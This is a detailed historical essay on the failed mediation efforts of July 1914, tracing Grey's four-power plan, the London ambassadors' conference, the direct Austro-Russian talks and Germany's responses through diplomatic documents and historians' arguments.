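# The failed mediation proposals of July 1914, from Grey's conference to the Halt in Belgrade

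## The July crisis and how governments negotiated in 1914

The July crisis was the diplomatic confrontation that began with the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, on 28 June 1914 and ended in the First World War. Most of the negotiating took place in the ten days between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to its neighbour Serbia on 23 July and Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August. During those days, European governments tried without success a conference of ambassadors, direct talks between Austria-Hungary and Russia, a plan for the Austrian army to halt in Belgrade (the Serbian capital, which lay on the frontier), telegrams between the German and Russian emperors, and several last-minute formulas.

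### Two alliances and a quarrel in the Balkans

Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy joined them in the Triple Alliance of 1882. France and Russia had been allies since 1894. Britain was closer to France and Russia but had no alliance with either. As Young explains in *Ambassador George Buchanan and the July Crisis*, Britain's 1904 entente with France and 1907 convention with Russia settled disputes about empire. The French and Russian governments nonetheless expected British backing in a crisis, and German leaders feared encirclement. In July 1914, nobody could be certain whether Britain would fight.

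Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Serbian nationalists hoped to unite Serbia with the millions of South Slavs under Austro-Hungarian rule, many of them in Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. The Serbian government had promised in 1909 to accept the annexation and live as a good neighbour. Russia was Serbia's patron, though no treaty obliged Russia to defend it. British diplomats thought that the Serbian government itself wanted a year or so of quiet to absorb its new districts and re-equip its army, according to the introduction to Gooch and Temperley's *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (1926).

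Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot the archduke and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital. Austro-Hungarian investigators concluded that Princip's group had got its bombs and pistols in Belgrade from a Serbian major and a state employee, and that Serbian frontier officials had helped the group cross the border. The investigators had no proof that the Serbian government had ordered the killing.

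Ministers in Vienna wanted to strike at Serbia but would not risk it without German support. Until early July they knew almost nothing of German intentions, according to Austria-Forum's *The First World War*. On 5 July Count Hoyos, a senior foreign ministry official, brought the German emperor a letter from the Austrian emperor and received a promise of support. The German chancellor confirmed it the next day in a telegram to Vienna, printed as *Germany's 'Blank Cheque' to Austria-Hungary, 6 July 1914*. He wrote that the German emperor could not interfere in the quarrel with Serbia, which lay outside his competence, but would "faithfully stand by Austria-Hungary". The promise is called the "blank cheque" because it set no limit on what Austria-Hungary might do.

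More than two weeks then passed, partly because the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed war until 14 July. Austro-Hungarian officials also timed the ultimatum for the end of the French president and prime minister's visit to Russia. When they learned that the French ships would leave about an hour later than planned, they postponed the delivery to 6 p.m. on 23 July, according to Austria-Forum. The two French leaders were then at sea for several days.

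The ultimatum, printed in *Collected Diplomatic Documents Relating to the Outbreak of the European War* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1915), contained ten demands. Serbia was to suppress hostile publications, dissolve a nationalist society, and dismiss officers and officials whom Austria-Hungary would name later. The fifth and sixth demands went furthest, requiring Serbia to let Austro-Hungarian representatives work inside the country to help suppress the nationalist movement and take part in the murder investigation. Serbia had 48 hours to reply. Other governments had less time because they received the text only on the morning of 24 July.

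On 23 July, before he had seen Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia, the British foreign secretary objected to their deadline. He told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that a government could always add a time limit later, but that setting one at the start might inflame Russian opinion and make it hard to grant more time, even if more time would bring a settlement. Serbia accepted most of the demands but not all. Austria-Hungary broke off relations on the evening of 25 July and declared war three days later.

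### The people in each capital

Sir Edward Grey ran British foreign policy as foreign secretary. His senior official, Sir Arthur Nicolson, had been ambassador in St Petersburg and cared a great deal about keeping Russia's friendship. Grey's main link to the German government was Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Lichnowsky had limited influence in Berlin because, as Young notes, German ambassadors commanded less respect from their own government than British ambassadors did from theirs.

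Kaiser Wilhelm II, the German emperor, had the last word on war and peace, but he was away on a cruise until 27 July. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg headed the government as chancellor, and Gottlieb von Jagow ran the foreign ministry. Helmuth von Moltke was chief of the general staff, which planned Germany's wars.

Franz Joseph, the Austrian emperor, was 83. His foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, handled the crisis from day to day, and Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, had wanted to attack Serbia immediately after the murders. Heinrich von Tschirschky, the German ambassador in Vienna, delivered German advice to Berchtold. Wilhelm had rebuked Tschirschky at the start of July for counselling restraint, before the German advice changed direction later in the crisis.

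In St Petersburg, Tsar Nicholas II, whose wife was Wilhelm's first cousin, had to approve any mobilisation. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, constantly saw four ambassadors: Sir George Buchanan for Britain, Maurice Paléologue for France, Count Pourtalès for Germany and Count Szápáry for Austria-Hungary.

### Good offices, mediation, arbitration and localisation

Diplomats had established terms for outside help in a dispute. Delegates of all the governments in the crisis had agreed on many of them at The Hague in 1907, in a treaty available as the Centre for International Law's *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907).

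A third party that offers good offices helps two sides to talk but proposes no terms. A mediator also proposes terms, which either side may refuse. The Convention gives good offices and mediation "exclusively the character of advice", and a mediator's task ends as soon as either side, or the mediator, declares that the terms are not acceptable. In arbitration, the third party decides the dispute, and the two sides agree beforehand to obey. Governments thought arbitration best suited to legal questions, such as the meaning of a treaty, and were reluctant to submit larger disputes to it.

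The Convention also provided for international commissions of inquiry to establish facts. One might have suited the dispute over Sarajevo, where a central question was who in Serbia had helped the killers, but the signatories had reserved these commissions for disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests". Berchtold told the Russian chargé d'affaires on 24 July that Austria-Hungary felt its very existence to be at stake. Another article recommended that each side choose a friendly power to negotiate for it for up to thirty days, but in 1914 only nine days passed between the ultimatum and Germany's declaration of war on Russia.

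Germany and Austria-Hungary answered all such procedures with localisation. In a note of 24 July the German government declared that the matter concerned only Austria-Hungary and Serbia and that the other powers should leave it to them. It warned that any interference would have "incalculable consequences" because of the various treaty obligations. Sazonov disagreed, telling Buchanan the same day that the Serbian question was only part of a general European one. Under the Hague rules, a party to a dispute could decline an offer of mediation but could not treat it as an unfriendly act. A government that favoured localisation could also refuse mediation between Austria-Hungary and Serbia while accepting it between Austria-Hungary and Russia. Proposals that did not make clear which of the two they meant caused a good deal of confusion in the following week.

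Grey had in mind the conference of ambassadors he had chaired in London from December 1912 to August 1913, after the First Balkan War threatened to pull in Austria-Hungary and Russia. He and the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian, French and Italian ambassadors agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia away from the Adriatic as Austria-Hungary wished, and worked out most of its frontiers. The work was slow and often tedious, but no great power went to war. The same five ambassadors were still in London in July 1914. A less encouraging precedent was fresher in Vienna. In October 1913 Berchtold got Serbian troops out of the part of northern Albania they still occupied with an ultimatum of his own.

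### How a proposal travelled

Heads of government and foreign ministers rarely met in 1914, so almost every proposal passed through an ambassador and a telegraph office. Grey drafted the records of his important conversations himself, usually by hand, according to Gooch and Temperley's volume. Clerks put confidential messages into cipher, normally as groups of figures, and sent them to the Post Office for transmission. Embassy staff deciphered them. The ambassador then called on the foreign minister, read the message out or gave its substance, sometimes left a copy, and listened to the answer. He reported the answer to his own government by the same route in reverse.

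Some telegrams picked up errors in transmission or deciphering. One that Grey received from Buchanan on 19 July has a gap where the London clerks could not decipher a code group. The hour of receipt on a Foreign Office telegram also needs care, because it seems to show when a clerk began deciphering the message, which could be some time after it arrived from the Post Office.

A British proposal sent to Vienna through Berlin took a longer route. Grey put it to Lichnowsky, who telegraphed it to Jagow or Bethmann Hollweg. They wrote a new telegram to Tschirschky, who spoke to Berchtold. With a reply by the same route, the exchange took four enciphered telegrams, and at each stop somebody could add a comment, soften a phrase or wait until the next morning. Reports could also mislead without deliberate tampering. On 24 July Paléologue assured Buchanan that France would, if necessary, fulfil all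 its obligations to Russia, and Nicolson and his colleague Sir Eyre Crowe based their advice to Grey partly on that assurance. But the historian Thomas Otte argues, in a passage that Young cites, that Paléologue was something of a maverick and did not accurately represent the more moderate line his government wanted.

Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, follows recent work arguing that the flood of telegraph messages confused and agitated decision-makers, and cites Paléologue's diary for 27 July, in which the ambassador complains that the telegrams and calls are making his head spin. Steury (2004), reviewing David Nickles's book *Under the Wire*, denies that speed was the problem, since Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks to produce its ultimatum. That argument is fair for the weeks before 23 July but less convincing for the days after, when ministers were often answering one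 proposal while cipher clerks already had the next.

Historians can follow these chains closely because governments later opened their files. In 1919 the German government published its foreign ministry's papers, which the socialist Karl Kautsky had assembled. Scholars cite these German Documents by number. The British series followed in 1926 and gave the original wording of telegrams that the wartime collections had only paraphrased.

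### What mobilisation meant

Continental armies kept only part of their strength in barracks. Mobilising meant calling up the reservists, requisitioning horses, issuing equipment and carrying the whole force to the frontier by rail, on a timetable that staff officers had worked out in advance. An army that finished early could attack one that was still mobilising, so generals watched their neighbours' preparations and pressed their ministers not to fall behind.

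Russia organised its army by military districts. A partial mobilisation meant calling up the districts intended for use against Austria-Hungary, which in 1914 were Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. It left out the districts along the German border, so it had the diplomatic advantage of putting pressure on Austria-Hungary without directly threatening Germany. A general mobilisation called up every district. Russian staff officers disliked partial mobilisation because they had no proper plan for it and feared that an improvised one would disrupt the railways if they needed a general mobilisation a few days later.

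German planners expected to fight France and Russia at once. They meant to send seven of their eight armies west, defeat France in about six weeks and then move most of the troops east. The plan relied on Russia mobilising slowly, so once Russian general mobilisation began, each day of negotiation reduced the time Germany hoped to have for beating France. In 1913, Moltke's staff had also stopped updating its alternative plan for a main deployment in the east. A war that began with Russia over Serbia would therefore open with a German attack through Belgium, and the first objective, the fortress city of Liège, had to fall within days of the mobilisation order.

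For this reason German mobilisation was very close to war itself. According to the preface to the Stationery Office collection, Germany, unlike other countries, could not mobilise and go on negotiating. The preface is British wartime advocacy and unreliable on motives, but the Liège plan supports it on this point. In the German government's own account, excerpted in *The July Crisis* (1915), German mobilisation had to follow a Russian general mobilisation unless Russia stopped its measures.

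Grey does not seem to have grasped this. He told Buchanan that Austria-Hungary and Russia would almost inevitably mobilise against each other very soon, and he hoped that both would keep their troops behind their own borders while the other powers looked for a settlement. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Young quotes, thought this a most dangerous thing to say to Russia. Grey's assumption had some basis for those two armies, since both empires had kept extra troops under arms during the winter of 1912–13 and stood them down without a war, but it took no account of the German timetable. Under Article 7 of the Hague rules, a government that accepted mediation could carry on mobilising unless the parties agreed otherwise, so a standstill, meaning an agreed pause in military measures during talks, had to be negotiated separately.

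## Grey's four-power conference and the direct Austro-Russian talks, 23–28 July

### 24–25 July: the requests for more time

Serbia had until 6 p.m. on Saturday 25 July to accept the ultimatum, and other governments first tried to extend that deadline. On 24 July Sazonov asked Berchtold for more time. Austria-Hungary had offered to show the other powers the results of its murder investigation, and Sazonov argued that this offer had no practical meaning unless they had time to study the evidence. They could then advise Serbia to accept any demands they found justified.

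Grey worked mainly through Berlin. On 24 July he told Lichnowsky that Austria-Hungary should hold back from military action to gain time, and that nobody could persuade it to do so unless Germany took part. The next day he told the British ambassador in Vienna, Sir Maurice de Bunsen, to support the Russian request in general terms. France and Italy sent similar instructions, but the Italian ones arrived too late to be of use.

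Berchtold had meanwhile gone to Bad Ischl, the spa town where Franz Joseph spent the summer. The Russian chargé d'affaires in Vienna, Prince Kudashev, could not get there in time. According to his telegrams, which the Russian Government printed in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), he wired the request to Ischl and repeated it in person to Baron Macchio, a senior foreign ministry official. Macchio predicted a flat refusal and confirmed it the same day.

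Jagow told the British chargé d'affaires in Berlin, Sir Horace Rumbold, that he had received Lichnowsky's telegram at 10 a.m. on 25 July and had immediately instructed Tschirschky to pass on the request for an extension. He added that Berchtold's absence would make an extension difficult. He was franker with the Russian chargé, telling him he doubted that Austria-Hungary would be wise to yield at the last moment, since this might make Serbia more confident. He agreed to forward the Russian request too, but would not promise to do more.

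In *Die Krisis*, a book defending his government, the German diplomat Bülow (1922) says that Berlin promptly forwarded the British request for an extension. His own references cast doubt on this. In the German Documents, the telegram warning Lichnowsky that an extension had little chance is no. 164, and the telegram sending the request to Vienna is no. 171. If the numbers follow the order in which the telegrams left, Jagow told Lichnowsky that the request would probably fail before he sent it to Vienna.

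Count Mensdorff, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in London, told Grey that his government did not regard its note as an ultimatum, and that if Serbia failed to comply, Austria-Hungary would break off relations and begin military preparations, but not operations. Grey was relieved, and now hoped to use the interval between mobilisation and the crossing of a frontier.

### Four-power mediation between Austria-Hungary and Russia

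Grey took the ultimatum to the cabinet on 24 July. Ministers had been absorbed in the dispute over Ulster, and The National Archives' *Sir Edward Grey's doomed quest* calls the news a rude awakening. With their approval, Grey proposed that if relations between Austria-Hungary and Russia became threatening, Britain, France, Germany and Italy should urge moderation in Vienna and St Petersburg at the same time. He did not propose to judge the quarrel with Serbia, and told Lichnowsky that he had no concern with it if it caused no trouble between the two empires.

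Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, argued that the four powers could say nothing in St Petersburg until Russia had taken some position or action. By then, he thought, it would be too late to mediate, because Austria-Hungary would probably march into Serbia when the deadline passed and Russian opinion would force the Russian government to act. He wanted immediate mediation between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, preferably proposed by Germany. Grey had been thinking of mediation between Austria-Hungary and Russia. He noticed the difference and asked Cambon to confirm it, but he kept to his own plan for another two days.

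On 25 July Grey added that the four powers would ask Austria-Hungary and Russia to keep their mobilised armies behind their own frontiers. Lichnowsky said that Austria-Hungary might be able to accept mediation with Russia without loss of dignity. Grey agreed, saying he had "no title to intervene between Austria and Servia [Serbia]".

Versions of the plan already differed. Count Benckendorff, the Russian ambassador in London, reported to Sazonov that the four powers would themselves refrain from immediate mobilisation, and that a German promise to do so was essential. Grey's telegrams of that day contain no such condition. The British government's first printed version of his telegram to Berlin lists Russia instead of Italy among the four mediators.

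On 25 July Jagow told Rumbold that he was "quite ready to fall in with" Grey's suggestion if relations between Austria-Hungary and Russia became threatening. The German government confirmed this to London the same day, reserving its duties as an ally. The promise committed Germany to very little. The government did not expect mediation to be needed, since Jagow still thought that the crisis could be localised, and the plan left Austria-Hungary free to punish Serbia in the meantime. The National Archives goes further and says that Bethmann Hollweg never seriously entertained the scheme, though that may be too sweeping for the end of July.

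Grey's colleague Sir Eyre Crowe doubted that friendly persuasion would work on Germany. In a memorandum of 25 July he wrote that the important question was whether Germany was determined to have war now. He suggested putting the whole British fleet on a war footing as soon as Austria-Hungary or Russia began to mobilise, so that German leaders would see the danger of fighting Britain too. Grey noted that the navy could mobilise in 24 hours, but he thought any statement to France and Russia premature. Sazonov pressed Buchanan for something similar that day. Buchanan answered that Britain could mediate better as a friend who might become an enemy if Germany ignored its advice. Grey followed this approach, which depended on German leaders taking that possibility seriously without an explicit warning.

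### Serbia's reply

The Serbian government delivered its answer shortly before the deadline on 25 July. It agreed to change its press law, dissolve the nationalist society Narodna Odbrana, punish the frontier officials who had let the killers through, and publish a declaration condemning propaganda against Austria-Hungary. It had already arrested Major Tankosić, one of the two men the Austro-Hungarian note accused of arming the killers. It said it could not find the other, Milan Ciganović.

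Several of these promises carried conditions. Serbia would dismiss officers once a judicial inquiry had proved their guilt, and would remove hostile material from its schools when Austria-Hungary supplied evidence of it. The Serbian ministers wrote that they did not clearly understand the fifth demand, which called for Austro-Hungarian help in suppressing the nationalist movement, but that they would accept any collaboration consistent with international law, criminal procedure and good neighbourly relations. Serbia outright refused only the sixth demand, that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the inquiry into the plot. It would hold its own inquiry, but said that their participation would violate the Serbian constitution and the law of criminal procedure.

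Serbia's reply ended by offering, if Austria-Hungary was not satisfied, to submit the question to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers that had helped to draw up Serbia's promise of 1909. Baron Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade, had instructions to leave unless Serbia accepted every demand, and he had left by half past six.

On 27 July Mensdorff gave Grey the best case for rejecting Serbia's reply. He admitted that it might look satisfactory on paper, but said that Serbia had refused the cooperation of Austro-Hungarian officials and police, and that without it nothing guaranteed Serbia would keep its other promises. This worry was not unreasonable, given the fate of Serbia's 1909 promise. Grey answered that he had never seen a country undergo a greater humiliation, and that Vienna was treating the reply as if it were a blank refusal.

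The British had added to the confusion by acting on a forecast of Serbia's reply. Earlier on 25 July their chargé in Belgrade, Dayrell Crackanthorpe, telegraphed that Serbia would agree to a mixed commission of inquiry, provided international usage allowed one. Grey passed the forecast to Lichnowsky and hoped Germany would encourage Vienna to view the reply favourably if it matched. Bülow complains that the forecast was inaccurate, and on the sixth demand he is right. Berlin sent Grey's message on to Vienna that night, but Giesl had already left Belgrade.

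Most governments did not see the actual text of Serbia's reply until 27 July. Bülow blames overloaded Serbian telegraph lines and a detour through Romania and Russia, which is more plausible than the suspicion of some French officials that Austria-Hungary had held it up. In Berlin, clerks then lost more hours copying the long French text, which was hard to read. The Kaiser was delighted with the reply when he first saw it on the morning of 28 July, but his government had already refused Grey's next proposal.

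### 26 July: the ambassadors' conference

On Sunday 26 July, while Grey was at his country cottage, Nicolson read Buchanan's latest telegram from St Petersburg. Sazonov had told Buchanan that if Serbia appealed to the powers, Russia would be quite ready to stand aside and leave the question to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Nicolson suggested inviting the other three to confer in London at once. Grey agreed by telegram, and the invitation went to Paris, Berlin and Rome that day. Benckendorff's report to Sazonov on 27 July confirms that Grey had heard Russia would accept such an arrangement and turned it into an official proposal.

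The invitation asked each foreign minister to instruct his ambassador in London to meet Grey immediately "for the purpose of discovering an issue which would prevent complications". If the ministers agreed, their representatives in Belgrade, Vienna and St Petersburg were to ask that "all active military operations" be suspended until the conference produced a result. The British government printed this wording in August 1914. It is probably one of the paraphrases that Foreign Office staff made in great haste, according to Gooch and Temperley, so resting an argument on a single word would be unwise.

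The proposal differed from Grey's earlier plan in several ways:

| | Four-power mediation, 24–25 July | Ambassadors' conference, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| When it would start | When Austria-Hungary and Russia threatened each other | Immediately |
| Where | Vienna and St Petersburg | London |
| Which quarrel | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Not stated |
| Who should hold back | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Austria-Hungary, Russia and Serbia |
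| German answer | Yes, in principle | No |

Including Belgrade mattered a great deal. Under the earlier plan, the four powers would step in only if the punishment of Serbia led to a confrontation with Russia. Now they would ask Austria-Hungary to postpone the punishment itself. Bülow calls this a complete reversal of British policy and says that accepting it would have meant giving up localisation. He seems to be right about that. When Bunsen explained the proposal to Berchtold on 28 July, he said Grey hoped the London talks would lead to an arrangement that made hostilities unnecessary, which plainly meant hostilities with Serbia.

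Sazonov's offer to stand aside, which the British government published in 1914, is enough to explain the change. But Bülow also writes that what happened in London that Sunday will probably remain secret forever, and hints that the British suppressed an important telegram from Buchanan.

The standstill covered military operations but not mobilisation, so Austria-Hungary and Russia could both have kept calling up troops while the ambassadors talked.

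### Italy and France accept

The Italian foreign minister, Antonio di San Giuliano, accepted the same day. He doubted that Germany would ask Austria-Hungary to suspend military action, but hoped that the action might in practice wait if the conference met quickly enough. He thought Vienna would not withdraw any of its demands, but that Serbia might accept the whole ultimatum if the four powers, through the conference, advised it to. Serbia could then say that it had yielded to Europe and not to Austria-Hungary alone.

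On 28 July the Serbian chargé in Rome told San Giuliano that Serbia might still accept everything if somebody explained how Austro-Hungarian agents would operate under the fifth and sixth demands. San Giuliano had noticed that Austria-Hungary's published criticism of the Serbian reply limited the agents to the investigation and excluded them from judicial and administrative measures. Austria-Hungary was unlikely to explain this to Serbia directly, but it might explain it to the powers, who could then advise Serbia to accept. Grey received the proposal the same day, the day Austria-Hungary declared war. The chargé may have been speaking only for himself, but the proposal specifically addressed the main point in dispute, which neither the invitation nor the German refusal had done.

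The French government accepted the conference on 27 July and authorised Paul Cambon to attend, but it had reservations about the standstill. Jean-Baptiste Bienvenu-Martin, the minister of justice, was running the foreign ministry while the prime minister was at sea. He thought a request to Vienna to stop military operations would fail unless Germany had used its influence there first. His ministry even considered it dangerous for the British, French and Russian ambassadors to speak in Vienna before the Germans had done so with some success.

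This caution came partly from a bad-tempered exchange the day before. The German ambassador in Paris had asked France to urge moderation on Russia. Bienvenu-Martin suggested that Germany might do the same in Vienna, or that all four powers might speak in both Vienna and St Petersburg. The ambassador replied that Germany had decided not to intervene between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and that he had no instructions about a joint approach. A senior French official concluded that the Germans were trying to intimidate France. Jules Cambon, Paul's brother and the French ambassador in Berlin, had a different reservation. According to Bülow, he thought the four powers did not need a formal conference because they could act together through ordinary diplomatic channels.

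### Germany refuses a "court of arbitration"

On 27 July Jagow replied to Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin, that the conference would "practically amount to a court of arbitration" and could be called only at the request of Austria-Hungary and Russia. Goschen answered that Grey's idea had nothing to do with arbitration. A German telegram to London the same day objected that Germany could not bring its ally Austria-Hungary before a European tribunal over the dispute with Serbia.

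Jagow's phrase misdescribed the proposal. The invitation gave the ambassadors no power to decide anything and asked nobody to promise to obey them. Grey explained on 28 July that he had in mind a private, informal discussion, and that the four powers would make no suggestion without first making sure that Austria-Hungary and Russia would accept it. Either empire could therefore veto a proposal before it was made, which made the conference a very mild form of mediation. The Hague rules also allowed outside governments to offer mediation without an invitation from the disputants.

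But Jagow had not seen that explanation when he refused, and the original text did not say how the conference would reach its conclusions. The proposal also left out Austria-Hungary and Russia, although both had sat with the other four powers in 1912–13. Serbia's reply, which reached Berlin that day, contained an actual offer of arbitration. It was not absurd to fear that Austria-Hungary would find it very hard to refuse a settlement once the four ambassadors had agreed on it.

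Bethmann Hollweg's version of the objection makes less sense. He told Goschen on 28 July that the conference would have looked like an "Areopagus" (the high court of ancient Athens), with two powers from each group sitting in judgment on the remaining two. But Germany had already agreed to four-power mediation between the remaining two, Austria-Hungary and Russia, and his complaint applied at least as well to that plan.

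Bülow counts the votes differently, arguing that Italy sympathised with Serbia and Germany would therefore have faced a majority of three to one. He also recalls that the earlier London conference had spent weeks and even months on a single village, and that by February 1914 Grey himself wanted no more conferences of that kind. Lichnowsky, who generally sympathised with Grey's efforts, wrote on 30 July that he too expected long negotiations if the ambassadors met in London. These are better arguments than the one about arbitration. Still, the danger of delay was a reason to insist on a proper standstill that covered mobilisation, and the German government did not ask for one.

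Jagow probably wanted to avoid having to argue Austria-Hungary's case alone. He had told Rumbold privately that the ultimatum left much to be desired as a diplomatic document and that Serbia could not accept some of the demands. At a conference, the German ambassador would have had to defend those demands or join the others in asking Vienna to soften them.

For a day or so, London did not realise how far apart the two governments were. On 27 July Grey heard from Lichnowsky that Germany accepted four-power mediation between Austria-Hungary and Russia in principle, while Goschen was reporting that Jagow had refused the conference. San Giuliano noticed the apparent contradiction. Goschen and his French and Italian colleagues concluded on 28 July that, if Jagow was sincerely working for peace, he could be objecting only to the form of the proposal, and that he might suggest a form of his own.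 Grey was ready to ask him to do so, but held back because a different negotiation seemed to have started.

### The direct talks, 26–28 July

On 26 July Sazonov had a long and surprisingly friendly conversation with Szápáry, in which they went through the ten demands one by one. Sazonov said Serbia could not carry out the first two without rewriting its press and association laws, and that enforcing the fourth and fifth might provoke terrorist attacks on the Serbian royal family and prime minister. He thought the two governments could agree on the others with changes of detail, provided that Austria-Hungary proved its accusations. He then asked Berchtold to authorise Szápáry to redraft parts of the ultimatum with him, to seek a wording that Serbia might accept and that still met Austria-Hungary's chief demands.

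Sazonov later said that Pourtalès, the German ambassador, had advised him to try direct talks. Grey had also been recommending them since 20 July, as Bülow points out. But Sazonov was now encouraging several procedures at once. On 25 July he had offered to leave the matter to four powers. In his conversation with Szápáry he also suggested that Britain and Italy might work with Austria-Hungary to end the tension. By 27 July Benckendorff had to telegraph from London to ask whether the direct talks were compatible with Grey's mediation.

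Sazonov replied that he was waiting to hear from Vienna. If direct talks proved impossible, he would accept the British proposal or any other that could lead to a favourable settlement. He repeated to Buchanan his offer to stand aside if the other powers agreed to a conference. Bülow calls this a Russian refusal of the conference, which is too strong, since Sazonov was keeping it as his second choice. But his preference for direct talks was convenient for Jagow. When Jagow turned down the conference, he told Goschen that Sazonov meant to exchange views with Berchtold and that it would be best to await the result before doing anything else.

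Grey went along with this. On 28 July he wrote that a direct exchange was "the most preferable method of all", and that he would suspend every other suggestion as long as there was a prospect of one. This was reasonable given that the two governments appeared to be about to negotiate, but it meant that Berchtold could hold up the conference by leaving Sazonov's request unanswered.

On 26 July Sazonov told his representative in Berlin to give Jagow the contents of his telegram to Vienna, the main point of which was a request to redraft the ultimatum. Unless the message never reached him, Jagow knew that he was setting the conference aside for talks that Berchtold was very unlikely to accept. Bülow's claim that the German government probably did not know about the request, and would not have placed much hope in the talks if it had, is therefore doubtful.

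Austria-Hungary could offer Russia a promise not to annex any Serbian territory. Its ministers had decided against annexation on 19 July, and Berchtold had indicated this to Kudashev on 24 July. Szápáry asked the same day when he could use the promise in St Petersburg. Berchtold told him on 25 July not to raise it for the time being. He gave permission only on 27 July, after Franz Joseph had intervened, and the promise now applied only as long as the war remained localised. Bülow, who is not sympathetic to the Russian case, finds Berchtold's behaviour hard to understand. By then the promise no longer met Sazonov's concern. He told Buchanan on 28 July that assurances about Serbian territory and independence would not be enough if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia.

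Nikolai Shebeko, the Russian ambassador in Vienna, had just returned from leave in Russia when he made a last attempt to keep the direct talks going on 27 July. He warned Macchio that Russia would not give way again as it had in 1909. He had heard that Sazonov and Szápáry were close to agreeing on what guarantees Serbia could reasonably give, and asked Vienna to grant Szápáry full powers to continue. Macchio promised to put this to Berchtold.

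On 28 July Berchtold refused to discuss or alter the ultimatum, or to negotiate about the wording of Serbia's reply. Sazonov took the declaration of war that day as the end of direct talks and asked Grey to arrange mediation urgently. He said mediation would have to stop Austro-Hungarian military operations, or it would only give Austria-Hungary time to crush Serbia. Austria-Hungary and Russia resumed their talks on 30 July, but by then both were mobilising. Shebeko now thought the conference in London offered the only hope of peace.

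### 27 July: Grey's request and Szögyény's report

Grey was back in London on Monday 27 July, and his tone had hardened. Newspapers reported that morning that the Royal Navy, which had been about to disperse after manoeuvres, would stay together. Grey had now read Serbia's reply. He told Lichnowsky that it went further to meet the Austro-Hungarian demands than anyone could have expected, that Russia must have advised Serbia to be conciliatory, and that moderation was now needed in Vienna. He asked the German government to urge Austria-Hungary either to accept the reply or to treat it as a basis for discussion.

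Bethmann Hollweg sent this request to Tschirschky the same night (German Documents, no. 277), with a covering message that Bülow prints. He argued that Germany had already declined a conference and could not dismiss this suggestion out of hand too. If it rejected every attempt at mediation, the whole world would hold it responsible for the war. Its position at home would also become impossible, because the German people had to see the war as forced on them. Serbia had apparently given way on a great deal. "We cannot therefore refuse the role of mediator", he wrote, and Germany must submit the British proposal to Vienna for consideration. He asked for Berchtold's opinion of the proposal and of Sazonov's wish for direct talks.

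Bülow says that with these words the German government recommended the proposal, but they do not really amount to a recommendation. Bethmann Hollweg gave reasons why Germany had to be seen to forward the request. He did not say that Serbia's reply was a good basis for talks, or that Austria-Hungary ought to wait.

Count Szögyény, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin, sent Vienna a much more damaging account of German policy on 27 July. He wrote that Jagow had told him in strict confidence that Germany might soon pass on British proposals for mediation. Jagow said the German government did not identify itself with them in any way, was firmly against Vienna considering them, and would forward them only to satisfy the British. He explained that Germany had to keep its good line of communication with London open because it was very important that Britain not side with Russia and France at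 that moment. Each time Germany forwarded such a request, it would tell Vienna explicitly that it did not support it.

Szögyény gave the example of Grey's request that Berlin support a softer line towards Serbia. Jagow had sent the British note to Tschirschky without instructing him to present it to Berchtold. Jagow could then tell the British that he had passed their wish on. If this is accurate, the German foreign ministry was giving its ally and the British opposite explanations of the same act. Its under-secretary had told Rumbold on 26 July that Germany, by forwarding Grey's hope for a favourable view of the Serbian reply, associated itself with that hope "to a certain extent".

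The German defence is that Szögyény, who was 72 and about to retire, misunderstood or garbled what he heard. Bülow argues that no politician would bind himself to oppose proposals he had not yet seen. He thinks Jagow must have been talking only about the ambassadors' conference, which Nicolson and Grey's private secretary had mentioned to Lichnowsky but which Goschen had not yet formally presented. Germany deceived no one about that proposal, he adds, because Jagow told Goschen plainly that he refused it. Bülow also points to an Austro-Hungarian document showing that Tschirschky did bring Grey's earlier wish to Berchtold's attention, whatever Szögyény thought Tschirschky's instructions were.

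Telegram no. 277 supports part of this. Szögyény had promised Berchtold an explicit disclaimer with every British request, but Bethmann Hollweg's message does not contain one. Bethmann Hollweg also asked for a reply, which would be odd if he wanted Berchtold to ignore the telegram. But Bülow's theory that Jagow was talking only about the conference does not fully explain Szögyény's report, which is all about proposals that Germany would forward. By Bülow's own account, Berlin never forwarded the conference proposal to Vienna. Grey's request of 27 July was a proposal of the kind Szögyény described.

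Szögyény may well have exaggerated, but he probably did not invent the attitude he described. His report and telegram no. 277 both indicate that Germany would forward British proposals because of how a refusal would look, but they differ on whether it actively wanted Vienna to ignore them. The difference hardly mattered to Berchtold. Bülow concedes that Berchtold apparently read Bethmann Hollweg's telegram in light of Szögyény's warning. Berchtold turned the request down on 29 July, saying that Serbia had opened hostilities and that Austria-Hungary had since declared war.

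### 28 July: Austria-Hungary declares war

Bunsen saw Berchtold on the morning of 28 July. Carefully avoiding the word "mediation", he said Grey hoped that conversations among the four less interested powers might still produce something Austria-Hungary could accept, with Serbia's reply as a fair basis for discussion. Berchtold answered, quietly but firmly, that he could not accept any discussion on that basis and that his government would declare war that day. He thought Russia had no reason to oppose operations that did not aim at taking territory. Austria-Hungary telegraphed the declaration to the Serbian government at Niš, where it had moved from Belgrade.

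On the same day, the American ambassador in London informally asked Grey to let him know if American good offices could be of any use. Grey thanked him and promised to do so, according to the ambassador's telegram to Washington (Page, 1914, *File No. 763.72/13*).

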